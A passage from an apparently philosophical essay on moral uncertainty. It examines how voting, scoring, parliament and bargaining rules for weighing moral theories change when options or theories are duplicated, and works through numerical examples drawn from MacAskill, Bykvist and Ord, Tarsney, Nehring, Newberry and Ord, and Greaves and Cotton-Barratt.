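This rule satisfies Updating Consistency because a theory's scores don't depend on its credence. Suppose A leads B in total, and T ranks A above B. Moving credence to T gives more weight to a score difference that favours A. The other theories may together favour B, but they lose influence, so A still leads. In Tactical Decisions, giving each option one point for every option ranked below it results in 27 points for A, 26 for B, 24 for D and 19 for C before the change. Afterwards D has 32, C has 31, B has 30 and A still has 27, so the winner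 changes from A, T5's last choice, to D, its second choice.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also argue from a property called Cancellation, which says that if, for every pair of options, the credence that the first is better equals the credence that the second is better, then all the options should tie. H. Peyton Young showed in 1974 that among rules that give each position in a ranking a fixed number of points, only Borda has this property. Cancellation is open to question, though. If credence divides equally between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, someone might prefer B because it is last in neither ranking, but Cancellation requires a three-way tie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that preferring B here resembles risk aversion, and that their approach is risk-neutral elsewhere.

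Duplicated options can change which option wins under the Borda rule. For each theory, the rule takes the number of options ranked below an option, subtracts the number ranked above it, and weights the result by credence in the theory. The philosopher Graham Oddie suggested a case in which a runaway train will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two versions of Kantianism, which both rank doing nothing first. One ranks the other two options equally, and the other prefers the switch to pushing. Flicking the switch wins by 50 to 40. But if Sophie can flick the switch either left or right, and lists these as two options, doing nothing wins by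 60 to 50.

The proposed repair is to use a measure to give each option a size. A measure is a function that assigns every set of options a number from 0 to 1. The whole set gets 1, the empty set gets 0, and the sizes of sets with no options in common add up, so dividing an option also divides its size. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it left-handed at 3pm tomorrow. An option's Borda score for a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it.

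| Option | Three options, no measure | Switch divided, no measure | With a measure, divided or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 | 13⅓ |
| Flick the switch | 50 | 50 each way | 16⅔ |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 | −30 |

The last column gives each original option a size of 1/3. The division could be unequal without affecting these scores.

This works because all three theories rank left and right equally. It can fail when they rank one variant above the other. In the example of the hundred delegates, sixty favour u and forty favour k. Suppose k is listed as k1 and a slightly inferior k2 that everyone ranks just below it, and the measure gives u half the space and each variant of k a quarter. Plan u then scores 60 × ½ − 40 × ½ = 10. Plan k1 scores −10 against u but gains 100 × ¼ = 25 because all hundred delegates rank it above k2. With a total of 15, the minority's plan wins by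 teaming, just as it did under the ordinary Borda rule. To prevent this, the measure would have to give k2 less than a fifth of the whole space.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord dismiss worries about tactical voting because a theory cannot misreport its own ranking. That is true, but whoever writes the list of options can still add a duplicate, such as k2.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher who works on moral uncertainty, has two objections to this approach. In the later one, from 2019, he doubts that any natural way of measuring the sizes of options would stop the decision from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. In the trolley case, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man takes up more than two sevenths of the space. Suppose a guard rail leaves fewer ways to push him, so that pushing takes up only a quarter of the space and the other two options split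 the rest equally. Doing nothing now wins by 12.5 to 10. The guard rail has changed whether Sophie should flick the switch, even though pushing comes last with or without it.

The measure does what it was introduced to do, since dividing the switch into left and right changes nothing, whatever sizes Sophie starts with. But this shows only that using a measure makes the rule consistent, not which measure to use. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer to score only the options available in the decision at hand, because nobody could estimate the total size of all the conceivable options above or below a given one. This makes the rule easier to use, but it also lets local details such as the guard rail affect the sizes.

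In the dissertation *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) makes the earlier objection, arguing that counting positions makes sense only if they stand for hidden amounts of value. Counting treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third. This may be a fair guess on average for human voters, but if a theory holds that value doesn't come in amounts, there is nothing for the guess to approximate. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that they use such scores to reach a decision, not to describe the theory's values. This answers the charge that the scores misdescribe the theory, but it doesn't explain why the number of options between two plans should matter.

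### Changing the points or the weights

Changing how points are awarded would not avoid the problem with duplicates. A scoring rule gives fixed points for each position in a ranking. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* that the only scoring rules independent of clones are trivial ones that always give every option the same number of points.

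The proof shows that all the middle positions must earn equal points, since otherwise clones could push other options into positions with different points. This leaves rules that treat only first and last places differently from the rest. Suppose two voters rank a > b > c, two rank c > a > b, and two rank b > c > a. Each option has two first places and two last places, so all three tie. Now replace a with two clones, so that each comes first once and last once. Each clone has half as many first and last places as b or c, so the tie breaks unless the points for first and last cancel out. A separate example deals with that case.

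Freeman and colleagues also use an older result by John Smith and Young. It says that a rule must be a scoring rule if it meets the three conditions in Goto's theorem about plurality (equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options and respect for winners that two groups share) and a large enough group can always outweigh a small one. Together, the two results show that a rule with these properties cannot also ignore clones, unless it always declares a tie. The condition about shared winners is similar but not identical to Updating Consistency, so this doesn't prove that Updating Consistency and independence of clones always conflict.

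A measure avoids the theorem by using information that isn't in the rankings. The economist Klaus Nehring instead takes the extra information from the ballots themselves. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023), which lists moral uncertainty among its possible applications, gives an example in which 99% of voters rank a first, b second and a long series of other options below. The remaining 1% rank b first, then the same series, and a last. With a hundred options in the series, b beats a under the Borda rule by 10,001 points to 9,999. Everyone prefers b to every option in the series, so those options are poor evidence about whether b is better than a.

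Borda in effect compares an option with each rival and averages the margins, counting every rival equally. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, proposes the Pluri-Borda rule, which weights each rival by its share of first places. In the 99% example, the long series has no first places and so gets no weight, and a wins. In the 60/40 example, the inferior copy k2 also gets no weight, so k1 gains nothing from beating it. Plan u scores 8 (0.4 × 20), while k1 scores −12 (0.6 × −20).

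Variants with some first places can still jointly defeat the leading plan. Suppose u leads by only 52 to 48, and K's delegates divide evenly between k1 and k2. If all 52 U delegates rank k1 above k2, then k1 beats k2 by 76 to 24. Plan u scores about 1.9, but k1 scores 10.4 and wins. Nehring regards full independence of clones as arguably too strict and requires it only for "exchangeable" clones, meaning that swapping them on every ballot would leave the overall set of ballots unchanged. Here k1 and k2 aren't exchangeable, because more delegates prefer k1.

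The Pluri-Borda rule also loses Borda's simple guarantee of Updating Consistency, because its weights change when credences do. It still behaves well in Tactical Decisions, where more credence in T5 changes the winner from D to C, which T5 ranks first.

### Value systems that measure how much better

Some value systems do specify how much better one option is than another, but without a common unit. For these, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose variance voting. Their rule rescales each system's values to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean), multiplies them by the credence in that system, and adds them up for each option.

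Equalizing variances is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence. A theory that values all options equally never affects the decision. If the values a theory assigns to the options are the coordinates of a point, that point's distance from the nearest point with all coordinates equal is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, so equalizing variances puts every theory at the same distance from a theory with no influence.

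This rule is also sensitive to copies. For example, two theories, T1 and T2, might have equal credence. T1 gives options x, y and z the values 1, 0 and 0.5, while T2 gives them 0, 1 and 0.2. The standard deviations are about 0.408 for T1 and 0.432 for T2. Dividing each theory's values by its standard deviation and adding the results gives totals of 2.45 for x, 2.31 for y and 1.69 for z, so x wins.

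Adding an exact copy of x changes T1's values to 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, which raises its standard deviation to 0.415. T2's values become 0, 0, 1 and 0.2, and its standard deviation falls to 0.412. Each copy of x now scores 2.412, but y scores 2.425 and wins. The copy reduces the influence of T1, the theory that favours x, by spreading out its values relative to T2's.

A measure over the options fixes this case, though someone still has to choose the sizes it assigns. If x, y and z each have a size of 1/3, and the two copies of x share its 1/3, the standard deviations return to their original values and x wins again. The fix is more complete here than under the Borda rule, because a slightly worse variant of an option has only a slightly lower value.

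Another solution, from the philosopher Ted Lockhart, is to make the gap between the best and worst options equal for every theory. An exact copy doesn't change this gap, so in the example x and y tie with a total of 1 each, with or without the copy. But equal gaps give great influence to theories that rate almost every option at the top or bottom of their scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion people in agony to ten billion lives saved. If the gaps are equal across all possible decisions, the 1% credence is enough to rule out lying to a murderer to save one's family.

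### Rules that avoid both problems

My Favourite Theory, a simple rule that needs only rankings, avoids both problems. It follows whichever theory has the most credence. Adding variants of a plan can't change which side that theory favours, and raising the credence in a theory either leaves the choice unchanged or makes the rule follow that theory.

The drawback of My Favourite Theory is that it ignores every theory except the one with the most credence. In another of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's cases, a judge named Julia thinks a defendant is innocent but fears that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options, from best to worst, as guilty, retrial, innocent. She has 34% credence in the ranking retrial, innocent, guilty, and 31% in innocent, retrial, guilty. My Favourite Theory tells her to convict, even though theories with 65% of her credence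 rank that option last. The rule's verdict also depends on how finely she divides theories, which is the cloning problem applied to delegates instead of options.

Random ballot, which ignores extra variants, avoids the conflict if each theory's chance of being picked equals its credence. Raising the credence in a theory then shifts probability from other theories' favourites to its own, which can't make the lottery worse by that theory's standards. But Julia would have a 35% chance of convicting and only a 34% chance of choosing a retrial, which no theory ranks last. Random ballot also never chooses a compromise that nobody ranks first. Nehring describes a case in which voters divide equally among several favourites but all rank the same compromise second. With three favourites, the compromise would win two thirds of the votes against any one of them.

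Maximal lotteries give compromises a better chance. Nehring notes that Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, this is the only rule that chooses any option that beats all others, ignores clones, and respects agreement between separate groups of voters. In Tactical Decisions, the lottery starts at 1/7 for A and 3/7 each for B and D. After credence in T5 rises, it gives 4/7 to B, 2/7 to D and 1/7 to C. This is an improvement by T5's standards, because a 1/7 chance has moved from D to C and another 1/7 has moved to B from A, T5's last choice.

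The improvement isn't always so clear. In the three-plan cycle from the discussion of voting rules, the lottery gave plan a 50%, b 20% and c 30%. Adding ten delegates who rank the plans a, b, c raises the chance of their first choice, a, to about 55%, but it also raises the chance of their last choice, c, to 36%. Whether the newcomers are better off depends on how much they dislike c, and rankings don't contain that information.

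Tarsney's own alternative to Borda is to accept every option in the uncovered set, introduced earlier with Copeland's rule. A copy has the same results against outside options as the original, so duplicates don't affect which side is in the set. In Tactical Decisions the set is A, B and D before the change and A, C and D after it. By T5's ranking, replacing B with C is an improvement. The drawback is indecision, since the rule still leaves Jane with three of her four options.

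Score voting on a fixed scale from 0 to 10, with marks weighted by credence, gives a single answer without using chance, except in ties. Raising the credence in a value system gives its marks more weight and can't reverse a lead that the system supports. Duplicates have no effect if, as required earlier, copies get equal marks and other marks stay the same.

For this to work, a mark of 7 must mean the same thing in every value system, and the scale can't depend on which options are on the list. Value systems that only rank options don't produce marks. Even those that measure value may have no common unit. Utilitarianism counts each year of good life equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Comparing how they value the same benefit, such as nine more years of life, doesn't settle on a common unit. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is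 the square root of its length in years. For a person who would otherwise die at 16, the nine years are worth 9 utilitarian units and 1 prioritarian unit. For a person who would otherwise die at 64, they are worth 9 utilitarian units but only about 0.54 prioritarian units. The exchange rate is 9 to 1 in the first case and about 17 to 1 in the second, and neither theory determines which to use.

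## What happens when the duplicates are delegates in a moral parliament?

My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory has the most credence, is affected by duplicated theories but not by duplicated options. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people ought to do whatever is best for themselves. If this person divides their credence in utilitarianism equally among ten slightly different versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite with 10%. The rule may then require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong, even when they are 90% sure that another act would be permissible.

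The same thing can happen to the hundred runs of an extrapolation. My Favourite Theory selects U, which has sixty runs to K's forty, but it selects K if an analyst records U as two variants with thirty runs each. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same proportions in a case about killing one person to save ten. A woman has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which recommends the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under the rule she should kill. She then notices a fine distinction between two kinds of utilitarianism and gives each 30%. Both still recommend killing, but under the rule she should now refuse.

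### When do two theories count as one?

A defender of My Favourite Theory has to say when two versions count as the same theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed treating two theories as one if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. This merges theories that differ only in name, or only about cases you are certain you will never face.

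Under this criterion, a single possible disagreement makes two theories distinct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one distributed equally. She doesn't know how much extra weight prioritarians should give to people who are worse off, so she spreads her 98% evenly over 98 versions of prioritarianism. All of them recommend the equal distribution, but they disagree about some rare cases that she might face. The criterion therefore counts them as 98 theories with 1% each, so My Favourite Theory follows utilitarianism, which has 2%.

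Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection needs one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. He rejects this because it can lead someone through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off than when they began. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. He argues that there must then be a better criterion for grouping them, which My Favourite Theory could adopt. He adds that if My Favourite Theory is biased against theories containing an arbitrary number, such as the prioritarian weighting, the bias may be justified, because arbitrariness is a fault in a theory.

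That last point counts the same fault twice, since Tracy presumably took the arbitrariness into account when she chose 98%. The reply about a better criterion is fair, but someone still has to supply one. Tarsney's variant of the rule groups theories whose values can be compared on the basis of their content, then follows the most credible group. This requires knowing which theories are comparable, and two prioritarian weightings can lack a common unit for the same reason utilitarianism and prioritarianism do.

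The criterion works even less well for endpoints. An AI system acting on humanity's extrapolated values would make far more decisions than Tracy will in her life, and even almost identical value systems would probably disagree about at least one of them. Nearly every endpoint would then count as a separate theory.

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory for a reason unrelated to counting. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You will then choose between an option worth 5 according to the theory you favour and 1 according to the other, and an option worth 4 according to both. My Favourite Theory always selects the first option. Before you read the paper, the expected value of this policy, conditional on either theory being true and measured by that theory, is 3.4, while always choosing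 the second option would yield 4.

Another way out is to add up credence by option instead of by theory. My Favourite Option recommends whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord illustrate the difference with Kira, who is choosing her dinner:

| Theory | Credence | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
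| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie, but it would switch to the linguine if Kira divided the human-centred theory into two versions with 20% of her credence each. My Favourite Option picks the linguine either way, because theories with a combined 50% of her credence permit it.

This works as long as the versions of a theory permit the same option. If ten versions of utilitarianism each permit only their own slightly different plan, each plan has a 9% chance of being permissible, and the egoist's plan wins again with 10%. My Favourite Option therefore still requires a way to decide which options count as the same, though not which theories do. It also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. The three meals differ little under Kira's human-centred theory, while some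 of them are seriously wrong under the others.

### How the parliament decides

The moral parliament lets each theory's delegates use their influence where they think it matters most. Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of happiness. The egoist delegates get their way on most questions, but the utilitarians can trade their influence on small matters for a concession on a large one. The person might end up living selfishly except for donating some income to research on risks to human survival.

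If the majority always won, the egoists would have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain as if the final decision were random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

Newberry and Ord call the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting". The arithmetic is the same as for random ballot, but the delegates can first trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. Because even a small group could win the lottery, the other delegates have a reason to offer it something. In Kira's parliament, sixty of the hundred delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, even though it is the worst of the three meals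 for Kira's own welfare.

They also argue that the parliament avoids the problem of telling theories apart, because delegates can vote as individuals. They say it makes no difference whether utilitarianism sends 90 delegates or ten varieties of it send nine each, provided the varieties "all have the same views on this choice".

### Do the variants vote together?

With that proviso, the claim is correct. If all ninety delegates vote for one plan, it gets ninety votes, whichever version of the theory each delegate represents. But different versions of a theory often favour at least slightly different plans. Suppose that each of the ten versions has its own plan for spending a budget, which its nine delegates vote for, and that the ten egoists all vote for theirs. The egoist plan then wins with 10 votes to 9 for each of the others, which is the result that the parliament was supposed to avoid.

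Newberry and Ord can reply that the delegates bargain before they vote. Ninety utilitarians who nearly agree should be able to find a plan that suits them all, and the rules let them propose new plans. If they differ only in how much they discount the future, a plan based on an intermediate discount rate may satisfy all of them.

The delegates may not unite behind one plan, however, because they believe that a lottery will decide. Suppose each version values its own plan at 100, the plans of the other nine versions at 99 and the egoist plan at 0. If every group votes for its own plan, each version expects 9% × 100 + 81% × 99 = 89.19. If all ninety delegates vote for one version's plan, that version expects 90, but the other nine expect only 89.1. Nine of the ten groups would therefore prefer to keep their votes divided. Vote splitting doesn't hurt the family in a lottery, since one of its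 plans has a 90% chance of winning either way.

The utilitarians would unite behind a compromise worth more than 99.1 to each version, because 99.1 is what each expects on average if a utilitarian plan wins. They would not object to choosing one of their ten plans at random and all voting for it, but the false belief that makes a majority negotiate with outsiders also leaves them no reason to do so.

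Telling the delegates the truth, that the largest group wins, would give the utilitarians a strong reason to unite, because otherwise the egoists would win. But once united, the ninety utilitarians would have no reason to offer the other ten delegates anything.

Actually holding the lottery would solve the problem, but it would leave a 10% chance of following the egoists. Alternatively, the parliament could keep the negotiation but have delegates rank the options, and decide by a clone-independent rule. If the ninety utilitarians rank all ten of their plans above the egoist plan, instant runoff or ranked pairs will choose one of the ten. Newberry and Ord present the parliament as a family of proposals that could use different voting methods, so their approach allows this change.

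### Power in proportion to weight

A voting rule satisfies split invariance if dividing a delegate's weight among identical variants never changes the result. Any rule that depends only on the total weight behind each ballot has this property. Plurality, the Borda rule and ranked pairs all do, even though these rules differ in how they treat duplicated options. My Favourite Theory does not, because it compares the weights of individual delegates.

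Some procedures convert weight into power before any vote takes place, where power may mean seats, money or a chance of deciding. Let f(w) be the power of a delegate with weight w, and let R be the combined power of everyone outside the family. If the family has one delegate of weight a + b, its share of the total power is

f(a + b) / (f(a + b) + R).

If it has two delegates of weights a and b, its share is

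(f(a) + f(b)) / (f(a) + f(b) + R).

As long as R is greater than zero, these shares are equal only if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

Only conversions of the form f(w) = cw, where c is a constant, satisfy this equation for every possible split, so power must be proportional to weight. Ten delegates of weight 0.1 must together have the power of one delegate of weight 1, so f(0.1) is a tenth of f(1). Three of them must match a delegate of weight 0.3, so f(0.3) is three tenths of f(1). The same argument works for every fraction. Power is never negative, so adding weight can't reduce it. The power of a weight that isn't a fraction, such as √0.5, must therefore lie between the powers of the fractions just above and just below it, so it has to be proportional too.

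Someone might prefer to set each delegate's voting power to the square root of its weight, so that large groups don't dominate small ones. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, U would have a power of 0.77 and K 0.63. But if U enters as two variants of 0.3, its total power rises to 1.10. If K instead enters as two variants of 0.2 while U remains whole, K has 0.89 and outvotes the majority. Squaring the weights has the opposite effect, so splitting reduces a group's power. U leads by 0.36 to 0.16 as a single delegate, but loses by 0.12 to 0.16 if an analyst divides it into three equal variants.

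Proportional power doesn't guarantee a fair result, because under majority rule U's sixty delegates can win every vote against K's forty. It also doesn't guarantee Updating Consistency, which concerns adding weight to a theory rather than dividing the weight it already has.

### Thresholds and whole seats

Many real parliaments give no seats to parties below a threshold, often 5% of the vote. In a moral parliament, a threshold would keep out theories that hardly anyone takes seriously, but it would also make representation depend on how views are divided into theories. A view with 12% credence would get seats if listed as one theory but none if split into three variants with 4% each. In Newberry and Ord's example, ten versions of utilitarianism at 9% each would all pass a 5% threshold, but if there were twenty versions at 4.5% each, they would all fail and egoism, with 10%, would hold every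 seat.

Rounding can have similar effects. The D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats, awards them one at a time. Each seat goes to the party with the highest quotient, its votes divided by one more than the number of seats it already has. Suppose a chamber has five seats, and U has 52% of the vote and K has 48%. The five highest quotients are 52, 48, 26, 24 and 17.3, so U gets three seats and K gets two. If U is listed as two parties with 26% each, the highest quotients are 48, 26, 26, 24 and 16. Each half of U then gets one seat, and K gets a majority of three with a minority of the vote.

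Other rounding methods can give a party more seats if it splits. The largest-remainder method first gives each party one seat for every full 20% of the vote, then gives any remaining seats to the parties with the most left over. Suppose U stays whole and K enters as three variants with 16% each. U gets two seats and has 12% left over. None of the K variants reaches 20%, but each has 16% left over, so they take the remaining three seats.

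These problems shrink as the parliament grows, and a simulated parliament can be as large as its designer likes. Newberry and Ord observe that assigning one delegate per percentage point of credence leaves fractions of a delegate, and that it's unclear what those would be. If all the credences are rational numbers, however, a large enough parliament can represent them exactly. Another solution is to count weighted ballots instead of whole delegates.

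A designer who wants a small chamber could fill each seat by drawing a run at random. Relabelling the runs then doesn't change either side's chances, but the minority can win control by luck. If U has 52% of the runs and each of five seats is an independent draw, K gets a majority about 46% of the time.

### Bargaining over a budget

Bargaining theory describes negotiation more exactly than the parliament does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as players who each stand to gain from an agreement. How much each player gains depends on the fallback, which is what happens if they can't agree. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains.

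Suppose U and K must divide a budget between their favourite causes. Each values only its own cause, in proportion to the money that cause receives. If they fail to agree, neither cause gets anything. If U's cause receives a share x, the gains are x for U and 1 − x for K. The product of the gains, x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/2, so each side gets half.

If U sends two identical bargainers, each gains x, the share U's cause receives. The product becomes x × x × (1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3, so entering twice raises U's share from a half to two thirds. Economists call the reverse effect, in which bargainers lose by joining together, the joint-bargaining paradox.

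This version of the Nash solution is called symmetric because it treats all bargainers alike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an asymmetric version that raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the product is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, and U receives 60% of the budget. If an analyst divides U into two copies with credences of 0.3 each, the product contains x^0.3 × x^0.3, which equals x^0.6, so U still receives 60%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note this property and call it clone independence, though it concerns duplicated theories rather than the duplicated options in Tideman's criterion.

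The two versions are closely related. Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) showed that the asymmetric solutions are precisely those produced by copying players in symmetric ones. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same effect as three copies of U facing two copies of K. Some weights have no exact equivalent in whole numbers of copies, and *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) notes that these correspond to the limit of a series of replications.

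Kalai's result means that even the symmetric solution can give each side its proportional share if every run sends one bargainer. Sixty U runs and forty K runs would divide the budget 60 to 40, whatever names an analyst gave them. The problem arises when each name on a list gets one seat instead. But even with one bargainer per run, adding forty more K runs would reduce U's share to 60/140, or about 43%.

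Splits leave the asymmetric solution unchanged only if they also leave the fallback unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, including the worst available result for each theory and a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. Dividing a theory into identical copies changes neither of these. But if the fallback followed the theory with the most credence, U would get the whole budget if there were no agreement. Splitting U into two copies with credence 0.3 each would then make the fallback give the whole budget to K.

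Two other bargaining solutions are unaffected by exact copies, even without weights. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every bargainer the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Maximin makes the smallest gain as large as possible, which requires a common unit for comparing gains. In the budget example, both give each side half. A second copy of U changes neither result, because its gain always equals the first copy's and so adds no new constraint.

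A variant that differs from the original has a complaint of its own. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) showed that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is no longer immune to replication if the agents who replace a player must share that player's gains. If U's two variants support separate causes and neither values the other's, three bargainers compete for the budget. Each gets a third, so U's family gets two thirds.

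| Solution | U's share as one bargainer | As two exact copies | As two variants with separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Credence-weighted Nash | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The effect on the last two solutions is small when the variants are similar. If each variant values the other's cause at 90% of its own, U's family gets about 51%. A more demanding variant can raise U's share further. Suppose one variant of U cares about the same cause as the original but values a budget share at its square, so it considers half the budget only a quarter as good as the whole. Maximin then raises U's share to about 62%.

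Kalai–Smorodinsky and maximin also ignore credence in these examples. A value system reached by one run in a hundred would get half the budget, the same as one reached by the other ninety-nine. Credence-weighted Nash avoids this, and in the linear example it gives U's family 60% however much the variants disagree about how to use it. But its shares don't always equal the credences. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a theory with 60% credence and diminishing returns to money, where value is the square root of the theory's share. With zero as the fallback, that theory would get only three sevenths of the budget, or about 43%. Dividing it into identical copies wouldn't change this figure.

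### Owning a share of the resources

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, instead give each theory a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to its credence, to spend as it likes. Theories make deals only when both sides benefit. In their opening case, Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Neither theory has anything to offer the other, so she divides her fortune according to her credences. If the first theory turned out to be two variants that both favoured deworming, each would own half as much and the pills would receive the same total.

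Giving every name on the list an equal share would not have this property, and real investors seem to make that mistake. Lloyd describes evidence that people offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while otherwise similar people offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks.

Ownership in proportion to credence settles what happens without a deal, but copies can still affect the deals. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people. If each spent its half of the money on its favourite charity, one would fund fertility treatment, the other would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories would prefer to spend everything on bed nets against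 malaria. On the authors' figures, spending the whole budget on one charity has these values:

| Charity | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Bed nets | 3 | 3 |

The fallback is worth 0 to both theories, and the Nash solution gives everything to bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric Nash solution and say that its difference from the asymmetric one is unimportant for their purposes. The difference becomes important if someone enters total utilitarianism more than once. If it is entered as two theories with 25% credence each, it gets about 1% of the money diverted to fertility treatment. If it is entered as ten theories with 5% each, it gets about 17% diverted, although its total credence and its share of the money are still 50%. Weighting the gains by credence would restore the original deal.

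For choices that can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two extensions. In one, each theory holds a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to its credence, and the winner decides, subject to any deals. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change its total chance. The other extension avoids randomness by choosing whichever option would be most likely to win the lottery. This has the same weakness as the parliament's plurality count. If ten versions of utilitarianism with slightly different plans had a 9% chance each, egoism would win with 10%. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't choose between the extensions. One author finds the use of chance plausible in such cases, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

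A bargaining solution that doesn't depend on how an analyst divides the theories may still depend on how the analyst divides the decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories. On the first, killing the one is slightly better than letting the two die, but reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the second, helping the homeless is slightly better, but letting the two die is much better than killing. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, it is to let the two die and fund work on extinction risk. On their figures, this combination has a value of 9 on both theories, while the two coin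 tosses have an average value of 0.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a bargain should cover whatever the person can decide at one time. Jenny can easily settle both questions together, though nobody can plan an entire life in one sitting. This answer is reasonable for people, but it makes the outcome depend on the decision-maker's mental capacity as well as on the theories and their credences.

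### Endpoints that vote on themselves

When endpoints vote on which value system to adopt, independence of clones stops a duplicate option from changing the result, but the duplicate's extra ballot still can. Suppose forty more runs stop at K, and an analyst records this second group as K′. Every endpoint ranks itself first and ranks K and K′ next to each other.

| Change | Plurality | Instant runoff |
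|---|---|---|
| None | U beats K, 60 to 40 | U beats K, 60 to 40 |
| K′ on the list, no new ballots | U wins with 60 | U wins with 60 |
| 40 new ballots for K, no new option | K beats U, 80 to 60 | K beats U, 80 to 60 |
| K′ on the list, with 40 new ballots | U wins, 60 to 40 and 40 | K or K′ beats U, 80 to 60 |
| K′ on the list, sharing K's original weight | U wins, 60 to 20 and 20 | U wins with 60 |

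When K′ adds forty new ballots, instant runoff eliminates one of the two K entries and transfers its votes to the other, so having two names neither helps nor harms K. But the new ballots still decide the result. If K and K′ instead share the original weight of forty, U wins as before. Keeping duplicates from changing the outcome therefore requires both a clone-independent rule for the options and a way to share weight among the delegates. Whether the new runs should share the old weight or add their own depends on whether they provide new evidence, which a later section discusses.

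Plurality appears to resist the extra ballots only because K's side splits its vote. Vote splitting could also defeat the majority. Suppose U's sixty endpoints all differ in the fifth decimal place and each votes for itself, while K's forty endpoints are identical. Each version of U then gets one vote, and K wins with forty.

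## What changes when endpoints are only nearly identical?

Independence of clones applies only when every delegate ranks the duplicated options next to each other. Value systems that differ only in the fifth decimal place agree on almost every choice, but if a single delegate ranks another option between them, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method no longer guarantee the same result with and without the duplicate. In practice, these rules usually still give the same result, but nobody has found a sensible rule that always does.

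### How one delegate breaks up a clone set

A delegate can rank a third option between two similar ones when it considers all three about equally good. Suppose it values u1 at 50.1, k at 50 and u2 at 49.9. It values the three plans almost equally, but it ranks k between the two variants of u on its ballot.

This becomes more likely as the number of delegates grows. Suppose each delegate values the two variants one point apart, and the value of k relative to their midpoint is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. Each delegate then has a 0.5% chance of placing k between them. The chance that at least one does is about 39% with a hundred delegates and more than 99% with a thousand.

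*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) calls the criterion "brittle" for this reason. Data from real elections support this criticism. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) found no pair of exact clones in any of 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties there often run several candidates for the same council seats. He used only the ballots that ranked every candidate, which left between 43 and 2,905 per election.

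### Measuring how close two options are

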